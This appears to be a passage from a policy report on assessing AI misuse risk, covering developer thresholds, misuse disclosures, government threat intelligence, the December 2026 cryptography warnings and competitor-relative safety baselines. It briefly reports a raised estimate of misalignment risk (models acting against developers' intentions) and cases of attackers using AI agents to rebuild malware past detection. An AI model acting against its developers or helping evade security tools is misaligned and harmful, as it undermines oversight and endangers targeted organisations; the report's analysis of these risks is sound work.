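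Anthropic was one of several companies that made this kind of decision in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. Under this approach, a developer treats a model as above the threshold unless it can show that the model is below it. If Opus 4 was below the threshold, the mistake led to some unnecessary refusals and extra expense, but wrongly treating the model as below the threshold could have been far worse.

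A finding that a developer "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability is vague, because it covers everything from a slight possibility to near certainty. It is a reasonable trigger for precautions but gives little indication of the size of the risk. Further testing sometimes resolves the doubt. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in its model Astra. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards and gathered more evidence. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra was over the Critical threshold.

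Anthropic also did not run its filters on its contractors' conversations with its models from May 2025 until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Contractors are probably less likely than anonymous users to be planning an attack, but this was a large exception to a safeguard that Anthropic had announced. Outsiders could not have found it by testing the public product, and they learned of it because Anthropic disclosed it in a risk report in August 2026.

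### What usage data reveals and misses

After release, a developer can also learn from how people use the model. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, covers two covert propaganda campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian, whose ChatGPT accounts the company had banned.

The Russian operators ran a supposed research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. They hired local people who apparently didn't know who they were working for, and used ChatGPT to help fake leaked documents, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). The Iranian campaign used seven invented Western journalists and nearly 100 articles, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026).

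The Russian operators mostly used ChatGPT for office work, including progress reports to an unknown superior that gave OpenAI an inside account of their aims. The reports revealed details of campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia, according to Huo (2026), in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*. A capability test can show that a model writes persuasive propaganda, but not that a particular government has set up a fake research centre in Latin America.

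But OpenAI saw only part of the operation. In most cases it did not see the operators creating campaign material with its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Much of what the centre published seems to have been original research by its unwitting staff. The operators' reports on the campaign's effects may also be unreliable, since the operators had a reason to exaggerate to their boss. To check them, an investigator has to look at what newspapers printed and how readers reacted, and most of that evidence is outside ChatGPT.

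Attackers also move between models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probably Russian operation that used ChatGPT to write video prompts, apparently for use in other companies' models. The 2026 follow-up, which has the same title, notes that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer leaves no usage records with the developer.

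Anthropic's misuse reports have similar strengths and gaps. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. In one, Russian-speaking spies targeted more than 20 organisations and used AI agents to rebuild their malware automatically whenever security software detected it. This is useful for risk modelling because it suggests that detecting malware may now delay attackers much less than it used to. In another case, criminals stole a victim's API key, a code that gives software access to an AI service, and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Such misuse can look like an ordinary customer's activity, so even a company's own platform data may mislead it about who is using the model. Anthropic also notes that anyone can download software that directs AI agents through the stages of a cyberattack.

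Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable or new, and says they are not typical of misuse. The cases therefore can't show how many attackers there are or what share of them use Claude. In the risk formula, confirmed cases give only a minimum for the number of attackers. That minimum could rise because misuse is growing or because Anthropic has become better at spotting it.

Even a minimum count of cases can be valuable for a rare threat, because when there are hardly any past attacks, a few credible attempts could change a risk estimate considerably. Anthropic's cases include biological misuse. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* called Anthropic's report the industry's first known admission that AI misuse overlaps with the development of biological weapons.

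### Why developers are poorly placed to supply some inputs

A developer assessing risk may lack access to information it needs, have an interest in the result, or lack the authority to decide the question. These problems often occur together, but solving one may not help with the others.

OpenAI can't tell how many propaganda campaigns use AI, because some of them never touch its products. A developer can respond by hiring people who know about such campaigns. Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, previously led threat intelligence work at Meta and co-founded a research lab at the Atlantic Council that investigates online disinformation, according to OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2025). The company can also pay outside specialists, as it did for some of its cyber tests of Astra. Large AI developers can probably afford more of this expertise than CAISSI can.

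Hiring experts works well when the information a developer lacks is public or is something the experts already know. An experienced investigator can recognise a covert operation from a few accounts, and a virologist can say which laboratory steps beginners fail at. It works less well when the information is in another organisation's records. An investigator who moves from Meta to OpenAI brings experience but loses access to Facebook's account data. The same applies to police files, hospitals' incident records and classified intelligence. Without access to such records, a developer can only guess at what they contain, though hiring experts would improve its guesses, perhaps by a lot.

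Hiring experts doesn't remove the conflict of interest either, since they then work for the company that wants to sell the model. In 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos-level model, less than three months after it had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for a public release, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The safeguards may well have improved that quickly, but Anthropic itself decided they were good enough while it stood to earn money from the release, and a competitor might have launched first if it had waited.

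Developers also write their own thresholds and can change them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. A developer can have good reasons to revise a threshold, such as new evidence about a threat. Still, a company that sets the threshold, runs the test and judges the result can favour the answer it wants at each step, perhaps without noticing.

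Outside review can find weak reasoning that a developer's own process missed. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument with access to some unpublished material and found that it did not adequately support the conclusion. This finding doesn't prove that the conclusion was wrong, or that commercial pressure caused the weak reasoning.

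Developers sometimes announce findings that are awkward for them, which is evidence against the most cynical view of their evaluations. OpenAI delayed Astra and announced that the model had reached the company's most serious cyber threshold. The Next Web reported that in August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning models acting against their developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low". Such announcements may also attract customers, however, by giving a company a reputation for building powerful models. A developer's conflict of interest is a reason to check its findings, but is not enough on its own to reject them.

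Even a developer with perfect information and nothing to gain would lack the authority to decide how much risk other people should bear. In August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of biology requests that Fable 5 blocked by about 85% to reduce false alarms, but continued to block requests in areas such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). Tests can estimate how many harmless and dangerous requests each version of a filter would block, but they can't determine how many biologists it is worth obstructing to stop one dangerous request. A looser filter benefits biologists who use Claude, but the risk also falls on people who have never used it.

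Developers can fairly answer that somebody has to choose a setting for the filter, and that public authorities have mostly not told them which one. Blocking everything until authorities decide would also harm people who had no say, such as patients waiting for new treatments. These are reasonable grounds for making a provisional choice, but they do not give a company the authority to settle the question for everyone else. A more accurate test of the filter would not give it that authority either.

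## What governments can add about attackers, targets and defences

Police forces keep case files on criminal gangs, intelligence agencies watch foreign hacking groups, and some government laboratories have studied for decades how hard certain weapons are to make. An institute whose staff have security clearances might be able to check a developer's guesses against this material. This would help much more with some guesses than with others.

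### How many attackers there are

In the UK, many reports of cyberattacks go to the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of the spy agency GCHQ that helps organisations defend themselves. In the year to August 2026, its incident team received 1,831 reports, gave support in 337 cases and rated 80 as nationally significant, according to *NCSC annual review* (Constantin, 2026).

Victims don't report every attack, so an institute would have to scale this number up. When the FBI got into the Hive ransomware gang's servers in 2022, it found that only about 20% of the gang's victims had contacted the authorities. At that rate, 1,831 reports would mean roughly 9,200 attacks. One American case is a weak basis for a British estimate, and the NCSC's reports cover many kinds of attack besides ransomware, so an institute might assume a reporting rate anywhere from 10% to 50%, which gives between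 about 3,700 and 18,300 attacks. If a typical gang attacked 20 British organisations a year (an invented figure), there would be between about 180 and 920 gangs. That range is wide, but police can narrow it whenever they seize a gang's records.

A planned British law would require regulated organisations to report significant incidents within 24 hours (O'Sullivan, 2026, *National Cyber Security Centre warns of AI-powered cyberattacks on critical infrastructure*). This should improve the count of incidents at health services and data centres, but probably not at the ordinary mid-sized companies in the ransomware model.

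Official counts also need careful reading. Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* reports 200 attacks linked to hostile states on British critical infrastructure in the first five months of 2026. Yet the NCSC rated only 80 incidents as nationally significant in the year to August. If the two figures count incidents in the same way, at least 120 of the 200 attacks fell below that level, and a developer that entered all 200 into its risk model as severe would greatly overcount severe attacks.

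Incident reports show who has already attacked. To judge who would attack if it became easier, intelligence agencies rely on informants, intercepted messages and long study of particular groups. These methods work best for states, because there are few of them and agencies have followed them for years. Constantin reports that the NCSC considers China the state best placed to use AI against critical infrastructure and thinks it highly likely that China intends to. The methods work worst for people who have never attacked anyone and have told nobody about their plans, who may be the people to worry about with biological weapons.

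### Which steps stop them

A government can also learn how attacks begin. In 88% of the incidents at large organisations in the NCSC's review, attackers got in through a flaw in a public-facing application, phishing, misuse of a valid account, or a remote-access service. A developer could use a breakdown like this to decide which skills to test, since skill at writing exploit code matters less for a gang that logs in with a stolen password.

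Investigators mostly see attacks that at least partly succeeded. If a defence stopped 95% of attackers at the first step, the case files would mostly describe the other 5%, and the first step might look easy. An institute could correct for this by combining these files with records of blocked attempts, which security companies and network operators hold.

The relevant knowledge about weapons is often classified science. A government weapons scientist might be able to check OpenAI's hypothesis that laboratory skill is one of the main obstacles for a novice. The scientist may know that more people fail at another step, such as spreading the agent. Publishing that would help anyone planning an attack. An institute could instead give the developer a test to run and a score to worry about, without explaining which obstacle the test represents. Or it could provide only a range, for example that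 reliable help with a certain class of problem would raise a small group's chance of success from between 1% and 3% to between 2% and 10% (invented numbers again).

These ranges would be less reliable than they sound. Much of what governments know about making biological weapons comes from state programmes with large budgets and trained staff, and a small group with an AI model may get stuck at different steps. There are few cases of such groups to learn from. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with money and trained scientists, killed more than a dozen people with the nerve agent sarin in 1995. Two years earlier it had sprayed anthrax over part of Tokyo without any known casualties, partly because it had used a harmless vaccine strain. Analysts could conclude from the anthrax attack either that biological weapons are very hard to make or that the cult made an avoidable mistake, which a good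 AI model might have caught.

### How exposed targets are and how fast defenders respond

A government can measure exposure by looking for weaknesses itself. In a pilot called Project DROMOS, the British government used frontier AI systems to search its own networks and found "hundreds of potential security issues, including critical vulnerabilities" (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The government plans to spend £70 million on a centre that will extend the search to critical infrastructure and the wider economy. An institute could use the results to estimate, for example, that between 5% and 15% of hospitals run a particular program with a known flaw. Such estimates should be fairly good for government networks. Elsewhere, their accuracy depends on which organisations let the government look, and those with the worst defences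 may be the least willing or able to do so.

Known flaws can go unfixed for years. O'Sullivan notes that after ransomware crippled the council of Scotland's Western Isles in November 2023, an audit found that many of the weaknesses behind the attack had been identified in 2021–22 but not fixed. Attackers are much quicker, and by May 2025 the time between a flaw's disclosure and its first exploitation had shrunk to days, according to NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*.

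Repair speed affects how much danger a faster attacker adds. Suppose a new AI model cuts the time that attackers need to exploit a newly announced flaw from five days to one. The table gives the share of organisations that would still be exposed when the exploit is ready, for two invented rates of repair:

| Rate of repair | Still exposed if the exploit takes 5 days | Still exposed if the exploit takes 1 day |
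|---|---|---|
| Half of the remaining organisations repair the flaw every 30 days | 89% | 98% |
| Half of the remaining organisations repair the flaw every 5 days | 50% | 87% |

A model that writes exploits quickly exposes few additional organisations where patching is slow, because nearly all of them were exposed anyway, but it removes much of the benefit of patching quickly. A developer that knows only how fast its model writes exploits can't tell which of these effects to expect. The NCSC or a large software company could measure how quickly organisations patch some kinds of software.

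Incident data can also show whether a new ability is already causing harm. By November 2026, software makers were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a month. Martin reports that experts had not yet observed a matching rise in exploitation. Attackers may need more time, or investigators may be missing some attacks. Attackers may also have already had more unrepaired flaws than they could use, in which case a high score on a test of finding new ones would overstate the added risk. Capability tests can't distinguish between these explanations, but another year of incident reports might help to do so.

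### The NCSC's forecasts as a worked case

The NCSC's forecast to 2027, published in May 2025, is an example of what governments already provide. It draws on classified intelligence, industry knowledge, academic work and public sources. Pat McFadden, the minister who presented it, called it a declassified intelligence assessment, according to Tech Monitor. The forecast covers only break-ins to computer systems, not other uses of AI such as propaganda.

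Its authors express likelihood with a fixed set of terms that is standard in British intelligence assessment. Each term stands for a published range of probabilities. The table matches some of the main findings with the risk-model inputs that they could inform:

| Finding about the period to 2027 | Term and approximate probability | Input it informs | What a developer would still need |
|---|---|---|---|
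| AI tools give a wider range of states and other groups the ability to break into systems | Highly likely (80–90%) | Number of attackers | How many new attackers, and how skilled |
| AI increases the volume and impact of break-ins, mainly by improving existing methods | Highly likely (80–90%) | Attempts, and harm per success | The size of the increase |
| AI makes attackers better at exploiting known flaws | Almost certain (95% or more) | Chance of success | Success rates for particular kinds of target |
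| Critical systems become more vulnerable to advanced attackers, if defences lag or stay the same | Realistic possibility (40% to just under 50%) | Chance of success | How likely defences are to lag |
| Attackers fully automate advanced attacks from start to finish | Unlikely (25–35%) | Attempts, and the skill they require | How much harm would follow |
| Everyone has access to AI for cyber defence | Remote chance (up to 5%) | Defences | Which organisations go without |

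Most of these findings give the direction of a change but not its size. In the earlier invented example, 100 criminal groups each made 10 attempts a year and caused $25m of losses in total. A forecast that the volume of attacks will rise would be correct if each group made 11 attempts, causing $27.5m of losses, or 20 attempts, causing $50m. The 80–90% is how likely the NCSC thinks it is that attacks will increase at all.

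The NCSC's most confident findings tend to be its vaguest. Five of its six key judgements use "almost certain" or "almost certainly" for at least part of their forecast, but a prediction that AI will make "elements" of cyberattacks more effective is hard to get wrong. The NCSC also doesn't rate the strength of the evidence behind each finding. A developer with its own evidence, such as a set of banned accounts, therefore can't tell whether the NCSC has already considered the same cases, and might count them twice.

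An institute could fill some of these gaps by asking the NCSC's analysts, who have access to classified evidence, the questions that Murray and colleagues asked their experts. Those experts disagreed most about quantities such as the number of attackers, which intelligence analysts should know more about than most people. The institute could then combine the analysts' estimates into a range and publish it, or give it only to developers.

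The forecasts would also need to come out more often. NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* appeared in January 2024 and looked two years ahead. The 2027 forecast followed 16 months later, and the current edition, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, came out in November 2026 and looks ahead to 2028. Developers release several generations of models between editions. The Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which includes the US and the UK, warned in June 2026 that AI was likely to increase cyber risk over the coming months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026). By early December, only weeks after the current edition, NCSC had published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

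Some of the NCSC's judgements changed little between its two latest editions. According to O'Sullivan, it still expects attackers to use AI mainly to speed up and scale existing techniques, not to hand whole attacks over to autonomous systems. It also thinks AI is unlikely to change hostile actors' basic goals (*The impact of AI on cyber threat*, 2026). Estimates of intent in a risk model would therefore need less frequent updates than estimates of attackers' speed or scale.

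One of the newer forecasts is much easier to check. The NCSC says attackers are highly likely to use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on British critical infrastructure by 2028. If the NCSC's "highly likely" forecasts came true about 80–90% of the time over several years, developers would have good reason to rely on its terms, but a handful of forecasts is too few to show this.

### Ways to share what governments know

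Declassifying a summary, as the NCSC did, lets everyone read and criticise it, but the summary has to leave out anything that would reveal a source. Governments can share more detail privately with fewer people.

Some existing services share a conclusion but withhold most of the evidence. The NCSC's Early Warning service alerted 8,500 organisations to signs of a suspected break-in during the year to August 2026, as Constantin reports. An organisation can act on such a warning without learning how the NCSC got it. An institute could treat a risk model similarly. A developer would submit its assumptions, such as that 100 gangs can carry out a certain attack, and the institute would reply that the figure is plausible, too low or too high. The replies would have to be fairly coarse, because a developer that could ask about 100 gangs, then 110, then 120 would soon work out the agency's own number,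 and perhaps which gangs it was watching.

Alternatively, a few of the developer's employees could get security clearances and read the evidence themselves. They could then ask better questions and design better tests. But they could not explain their reasons to most colleagues, who might have to accept an expensive safeguard on trust. Small companies and foreign developers would probably have fewer cleared staff, or none.

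An independent organisation could also do the work that requires security clearances. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed giving it to federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. These centres already work with the agencies responsible for benchmarking AI models under Executive Order 14409. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Federal agencies with the necessary clearances would still make the final decision. The Federation acknowledges that an extra assessor would add time and cost. The centres' independence from developers is an advantage, but they depend on government funding, which could influence their assessments if an agency had a preferred answer.

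Institutes could also share threat information with each other, so that a company selling in several countries gets a consistent account of the same gangs from each. But intelligence agencies often restrict what their partners can pass on, so the information institutes share might add little to what is already published.

### What the institutes publish now

The institutes publish little about attackers, targets or defences. The British government says that the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which is based largely on the institute's tests of models, is not an assessment of present real-world risk. That is a fair description of capability testing, but a developer who wants to know how many attackers there are or how well hospitals are defended has to look elsewhere. In the UK, the obvious place is the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a different organisation.

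Some of UK AISI's work concerns attackers, targets and defences. It wrote a piece with the NCSC on how defenders can use AI to strengthen systems, detect and investigate threats, and automate their response. Its comparisons of open-weight and closed models are also relevant, as is CAISI's work on foreign AI systems. UK AISI's criminal misuse team may well know more than it publishes.

Nobody seems to publish regular estimates of the inputs themselves, such as how many groups could carry out a given attack and how long their likely targets take to repair a flaw. The institutes may have good reasons for not doing so. They hired technical staff to test models, and the police and intelligence agencies already have the records and the experience to interpret them. An institute that tried to duplicate the agencies' work would probably do it badly. It would be more useful as a translator, since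 its staff understand both what a benchmark score means and what inputs a risk model requires.

### The cryptography warnings of December 2026

In 2026, AI developers made discoveries whose danger depended heavily on conditions outside their laboratories, and they published some of them. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two new attacks. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and the other worked on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so there was little reason to keep them secret.

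The December warnings stemmed from weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet today. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models and promptly reported them to the US government, according to the companies' joint statement (Anthropic and OpenAI, 2026). VandeHei (2026) writes in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Google had also reported progress, though to a lesser extent, and that the companies told both CAISSI and the National Security Agency (NSA), the American code-making and code-breaking agency. The companies had not broken encryption, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

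The government's response is partly in dispute. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a New York Times report that the NSA asked the two companies to halt this research and limit any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency. VandeHei also reports a request to pause, and says it is unclear whether every company complied. Some intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work. On 8 December the NSA disputed the reports and said it wasn't slowing AI, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

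The first public warnings came on 2 December and were hard to interpret. Three federal bodies, including the NSA, said that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some current cryptography, but that there was no immediate and widespread threat. In its own notice that day, the NSA described a "significant threat" to the encryption that keeps sensitive information safe. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Both could be true if one was about how soon attacks would come and the other about how bad they would be, but a hospital deciding how urgently to replace its systems could not tell whether that was the explanation.

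In their joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said that the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics. They had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. They would not publish their methods, had restricted access to the findings, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. The companies did not mention a pause. They argued that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

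A simple rule from the mathematician Michele Mosca helps to show why neither side could assess this risk alone. An attacker can copy encrypted data today and read it once a method of breaking the encryption exists. So an organisation is in trouble if:

**years the data must stay secret + years needed to switch encryption > years until an attacker can break it**

A hospital that must protect records for 10 years and needs three years to switch is already too late if attackers can break its current encryption within 13 years. The hospital knows how long its records must stay secret and can work out with its suppliers how long a switch would take. The AI companies know how fast their models are improving at the mathematics. Intelligence agencies are best placed to judge whether a hostile state is close to the same discovery or could steal it. Anthropic and OpenAI responded by shortening the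 part they controlled, moving the switch for their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027.

In this case, the companies reported the capability and the government advised defenders, which is close to the proposed division of labour. The institute's part is less clear, because CAISSI received the information but the NSA seems to have led the response. VandeHei describes the NSA as the only federal agency with the skills and staff both to test the top models for dangerous abilities and to handle a sudden encryption crisis.

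### Secrecy and thin evidence

Neither the agencies nor the companies named the affected algorithms. A bank could still follow the advice to move to the post-quantum standards, because that was the right step whichever of its older systems were weak. Many AI risks have no such general remedy. If officials knew that a particular laboratory procedure was the main barrier to a biological weapon, AI developers and laboratory equipment suppliers would each need some detail to help keep that barrier in place. Withholding the detail to keep it from attackers would also keep it from these companies.

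Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to catch. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. Officials may have had good reasons, but other developers can't learn from decisions they never hear about, and outside experts can't point out bad assumptions behind them. An institute could reduce this problem by publishing its ranges with the date and general type of evidence, letting cleared outsiders review the rest, and releasing more once the information is no longer useful to attackers. The public would still have to take a good deal on trust.

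Another fair objection is that governments may have little to share. Small groups leave fewer traces than states do, and intelligence even on states' secret weapons programmes has been badly wrong in both directions. Western agencies greatly underestimated the Soviet biological weapons programme until a senior scientist defected in 1989. In 2002 American agencies had high confidence that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons, but the inspectors who searched after the invasion found no stockpiles.

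Statistics can't make up for this. If a certain kind of attack has not happened in 30 years, the record is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with any yearly chance up to about 10%. The expected harm is 100 times greater at a yearly chance of 10% than at one in a thousand.

A government that has looked for attackers and found none still knows more than a developer that hasn't looked. Suppose both initially estimate a 20% chance that some group is working on a biological weapon. If the government's agencies would detect such a group 70% of the time, finding nothing should lower the government's estimate to about 7%. If they would detect one only 10% of the time, the estimate should fall only to about 18%. Agencies may not know their detection rate for such groups, since they learn about the ones they missed only after an attack or by luck. An institute that passed on the 7% alone would be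 hiding its least certain assumption, so it should give developers the whole range and the detection rates behind it.

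## Measuring and limiting total risk across all developers

Even if a developer knew everything about attackers and targets, its estimate of the risk its new model adds would depend on what it compared the model with. A model that helps criminals break into hospitals adds a lot of danger compared with a world without AI, but it may add very little if a rival's model already does the same. Both estimates can be correct, but a company that reports only the smaller one leaves out the danger that all the models create together.

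### How the baseline changes the answer

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the London non-profit Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes several baselines for frontier AI. An assessor can compare a model with human performance, the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model or a competitor's model. Another option is a world without AI, which Murray and colleagues use in their risk models.

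The invented ransomware example shows how much the choice matters. Criminals cause $25m of losses a year without AI. Suppose that various developers then make ten releases between them, and each raises the yearly loss by 5%. No single release looks alarming, but together they raise the loss by 63%, to $40.7m, because each increase comes on top of the earlier ones. The table shows how much the tenth release seems to add, depending on the baseline:

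| Baseline for the tenth release | Yearly loss in the baseline | Loss the release seems to add |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | $25.0m | $15.7m (63%) |
| A fixed past year, when three of the models existed | $28.9m | $11.8m (41%) |
| The time of the developer's last model, the eighth release | $36.9m | $3.8m (10%) |
| Everything competitors already offer | $38.8m | $1.9m (5%) |

If every developer promised not to release a model that adds more than 10% to the risk from what is already available, all ten releases would pass. So would the next ten, by which time the loss would be about $66m. A developer could also keep the promise by splitting one big improvement into several small releases.

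The 5% figure is still useful as the best estimate of what the tenth developer's own decision changes, since the other nine models exist whatever that developer does. But no single decision accounts for the $15.7m a year that AI adds in total, so somebody has to track that total separately.

Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, similarly distinguish two baselines for measuring a model's marginal risk. A "pre-AI" baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for example by assuming only 2023 technology, while a "post-AI" baseline includes the riskiest models already available. They found developers' frameworks inconsistent about which baseline applied. They warn that a shift towards post-AI baselines could make each model look safe while the combined risk becomes unacceptable.

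Some thresholds use a fixed date. OpenAI measures the help its models give novices against a baseline of the tools available in 2021. For new chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) suggests a comparison with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. A fixed date stops the baseline from rising with every release, but it gets harder to use as time passes. By 2030, nobody will be able to observe how criminals would have fared with 2023 technology, and defenders will have changed their methods too, so experts will have to imagine that world and may disagree about it more each year.

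### What the frameworks allow when a competitor is less careful

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published frontier safety frameworks. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of these referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models:

| Developer | How competitors' models mattered in October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | It might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones |
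| OpenAI | It could adjust its safeguards if another developer released a model with High or Critical abilities without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | It might adjust its security levels if its model was not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security |
| Meta | A model reached the critical threshold only if an attack would not happen without "this particular model" |
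| Microsoft | It considered how much a model helped beyond existing tools, including open-weight models |
| Amazon | It considered how much a model helped beyond existing tools and public research, which might include other models |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reserved the right to relax their own protections, while Meta, Microsoft and Amazon made the comparison part of the assessment. Taken literally, Meta's definition has the odd consequence that if two companies released equally dangerous models, neither model would reach the threshold, because an attacker could use one in place of the other.

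Some of this wording may have changed since. In September 2025, Google DeepMind had already removed a broader line that made its adoption of its own protocols partly dependent on whether others adopted similar ones.

OpenAI attached the most conditions. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, the company would first have to "rigorously confirm" that a rival had released such a model without comparable safeguards. It would also have to judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause still drew criticism when OpenAI introduced it.

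Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, and the July version, which Anthropic (2026) still listed as current on 2 December, no longer has the exception for careless rivals. But it also drops the promise that the exception qualified, which was to bring the risk from Anthropic's own models down to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone.

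The new policy makes it harder for Anthropic to use competitors as an excuse without anyone noticing. If Anthropic concludes that the industry's total risk is high but goes ahead partly because its own share is small, it must publish how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', how that comparison affected its decision, and what it has done to encourage regulation. If its small share is a major reason for the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board, must both approve.

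Anthropic also commits to raising its standards in some cases, depending on how it compares with competitors, for models that cross its threshold for automating AI research. If every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, Anthropic will match or exceed their protections, and delay its own models until it does. If Anthropic is clearly ahead of every competitor, it will delay its models until it can make a strong case itself.

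These commitments may soon matter. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). It based this on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, and did not think its newest released model had reached it. But the commitments also require strong evidence about competitors' models, and Anthropic expects that it will often lack enough information to tell whether the commitments apply.

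GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* concludes that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. It also raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

### The developers' reasons

Developers have a serious argument that strict safeguards on one model might make nobody much safer if an equally capable model is available with hardly any. Many attackers would simply use the less protected model, while the strict safeguards would still block some customers with legitimate questions, such as biologists and security staff.

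Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace of development, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic wrote in its July policy that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has also argued that a careful company can lead others to improve their safety practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. Other companies then tend to take more interest in those practices. This is a reason for a careful company to stay near the frontier of AI development, but it counts against competitor clauses, because a company that lowers its safeguards to just above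 a rival's sets a weaker example.

Some recent evidence suggests that a leading company can hold back alone, at least for a while. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026 so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. The pause applies to releases, and Amodei still considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable. The pause is too recent to show what the company loses by pausing or whether rivals will follow.

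The argument's main weakness is that every developer can use it. Williams and colleagues compare this to the case of a worker who spends a career in five asbestos mines, where exposure in any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner can truthfully say that better precautions at that mine alone would not have saved the worker. Some courts would hold all five owners liable anyway.

A promise to stay more protective than the rival only partly solves this. Suppose most companies' safeguards stop 90% of attackers, and then a newcomer releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop 20%. Each of the others could drop to 25% and keep its promise, so the least careful company would set the standard for nearly everyone. Many small reductions could also add up before anybody noticed.

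Other industries also compare risks, but usually to set a minimum level of safety. European transport regulators use the principle that a new system must be at least as safe as existing ones. Williams and colleagues point out that it is hard to imagine an aviation company persuading its regulator to relax a safety measure because a competitor had killed more people.

### What a company would have to show

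Before relaxing anything, a company would have to show that the rival's model had crossed a capability threshold. Companies struggle to establish this even for their own models, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. For a rival's model, they may have to rely on published scores from tests they can't repeat, and a rival may exaggerate its model's abilities to sell it. Companies sometimes agree to test each other's models, which helps, but a careless developer is probably the least likely to agree.

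The company would also have to show that the rival's safeguards were weaker. Rivals keep some of their safeguards secret, for commercial reasons or because attackers could use the details. An outsider who sends the model a thousand dangerous requests can count the refusals, but can't see whether staff later ban the account. Two companies may also get equal protection from different methods, such as training a model to refuse or filtering its answers. A company under pressure to compete may be too ready to believe its own safeguards are better.

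The hardest thing to show is that relaxing safeguards would not meaningfully increase the total risk. For misuse, Williams and colleagues identify three conditions that would have to hold:

- attackers know that the rival's risky model exists
- they can switch to it easily
- they gain nothing by using both models together

They consider the first two questionable and the third unlikely.

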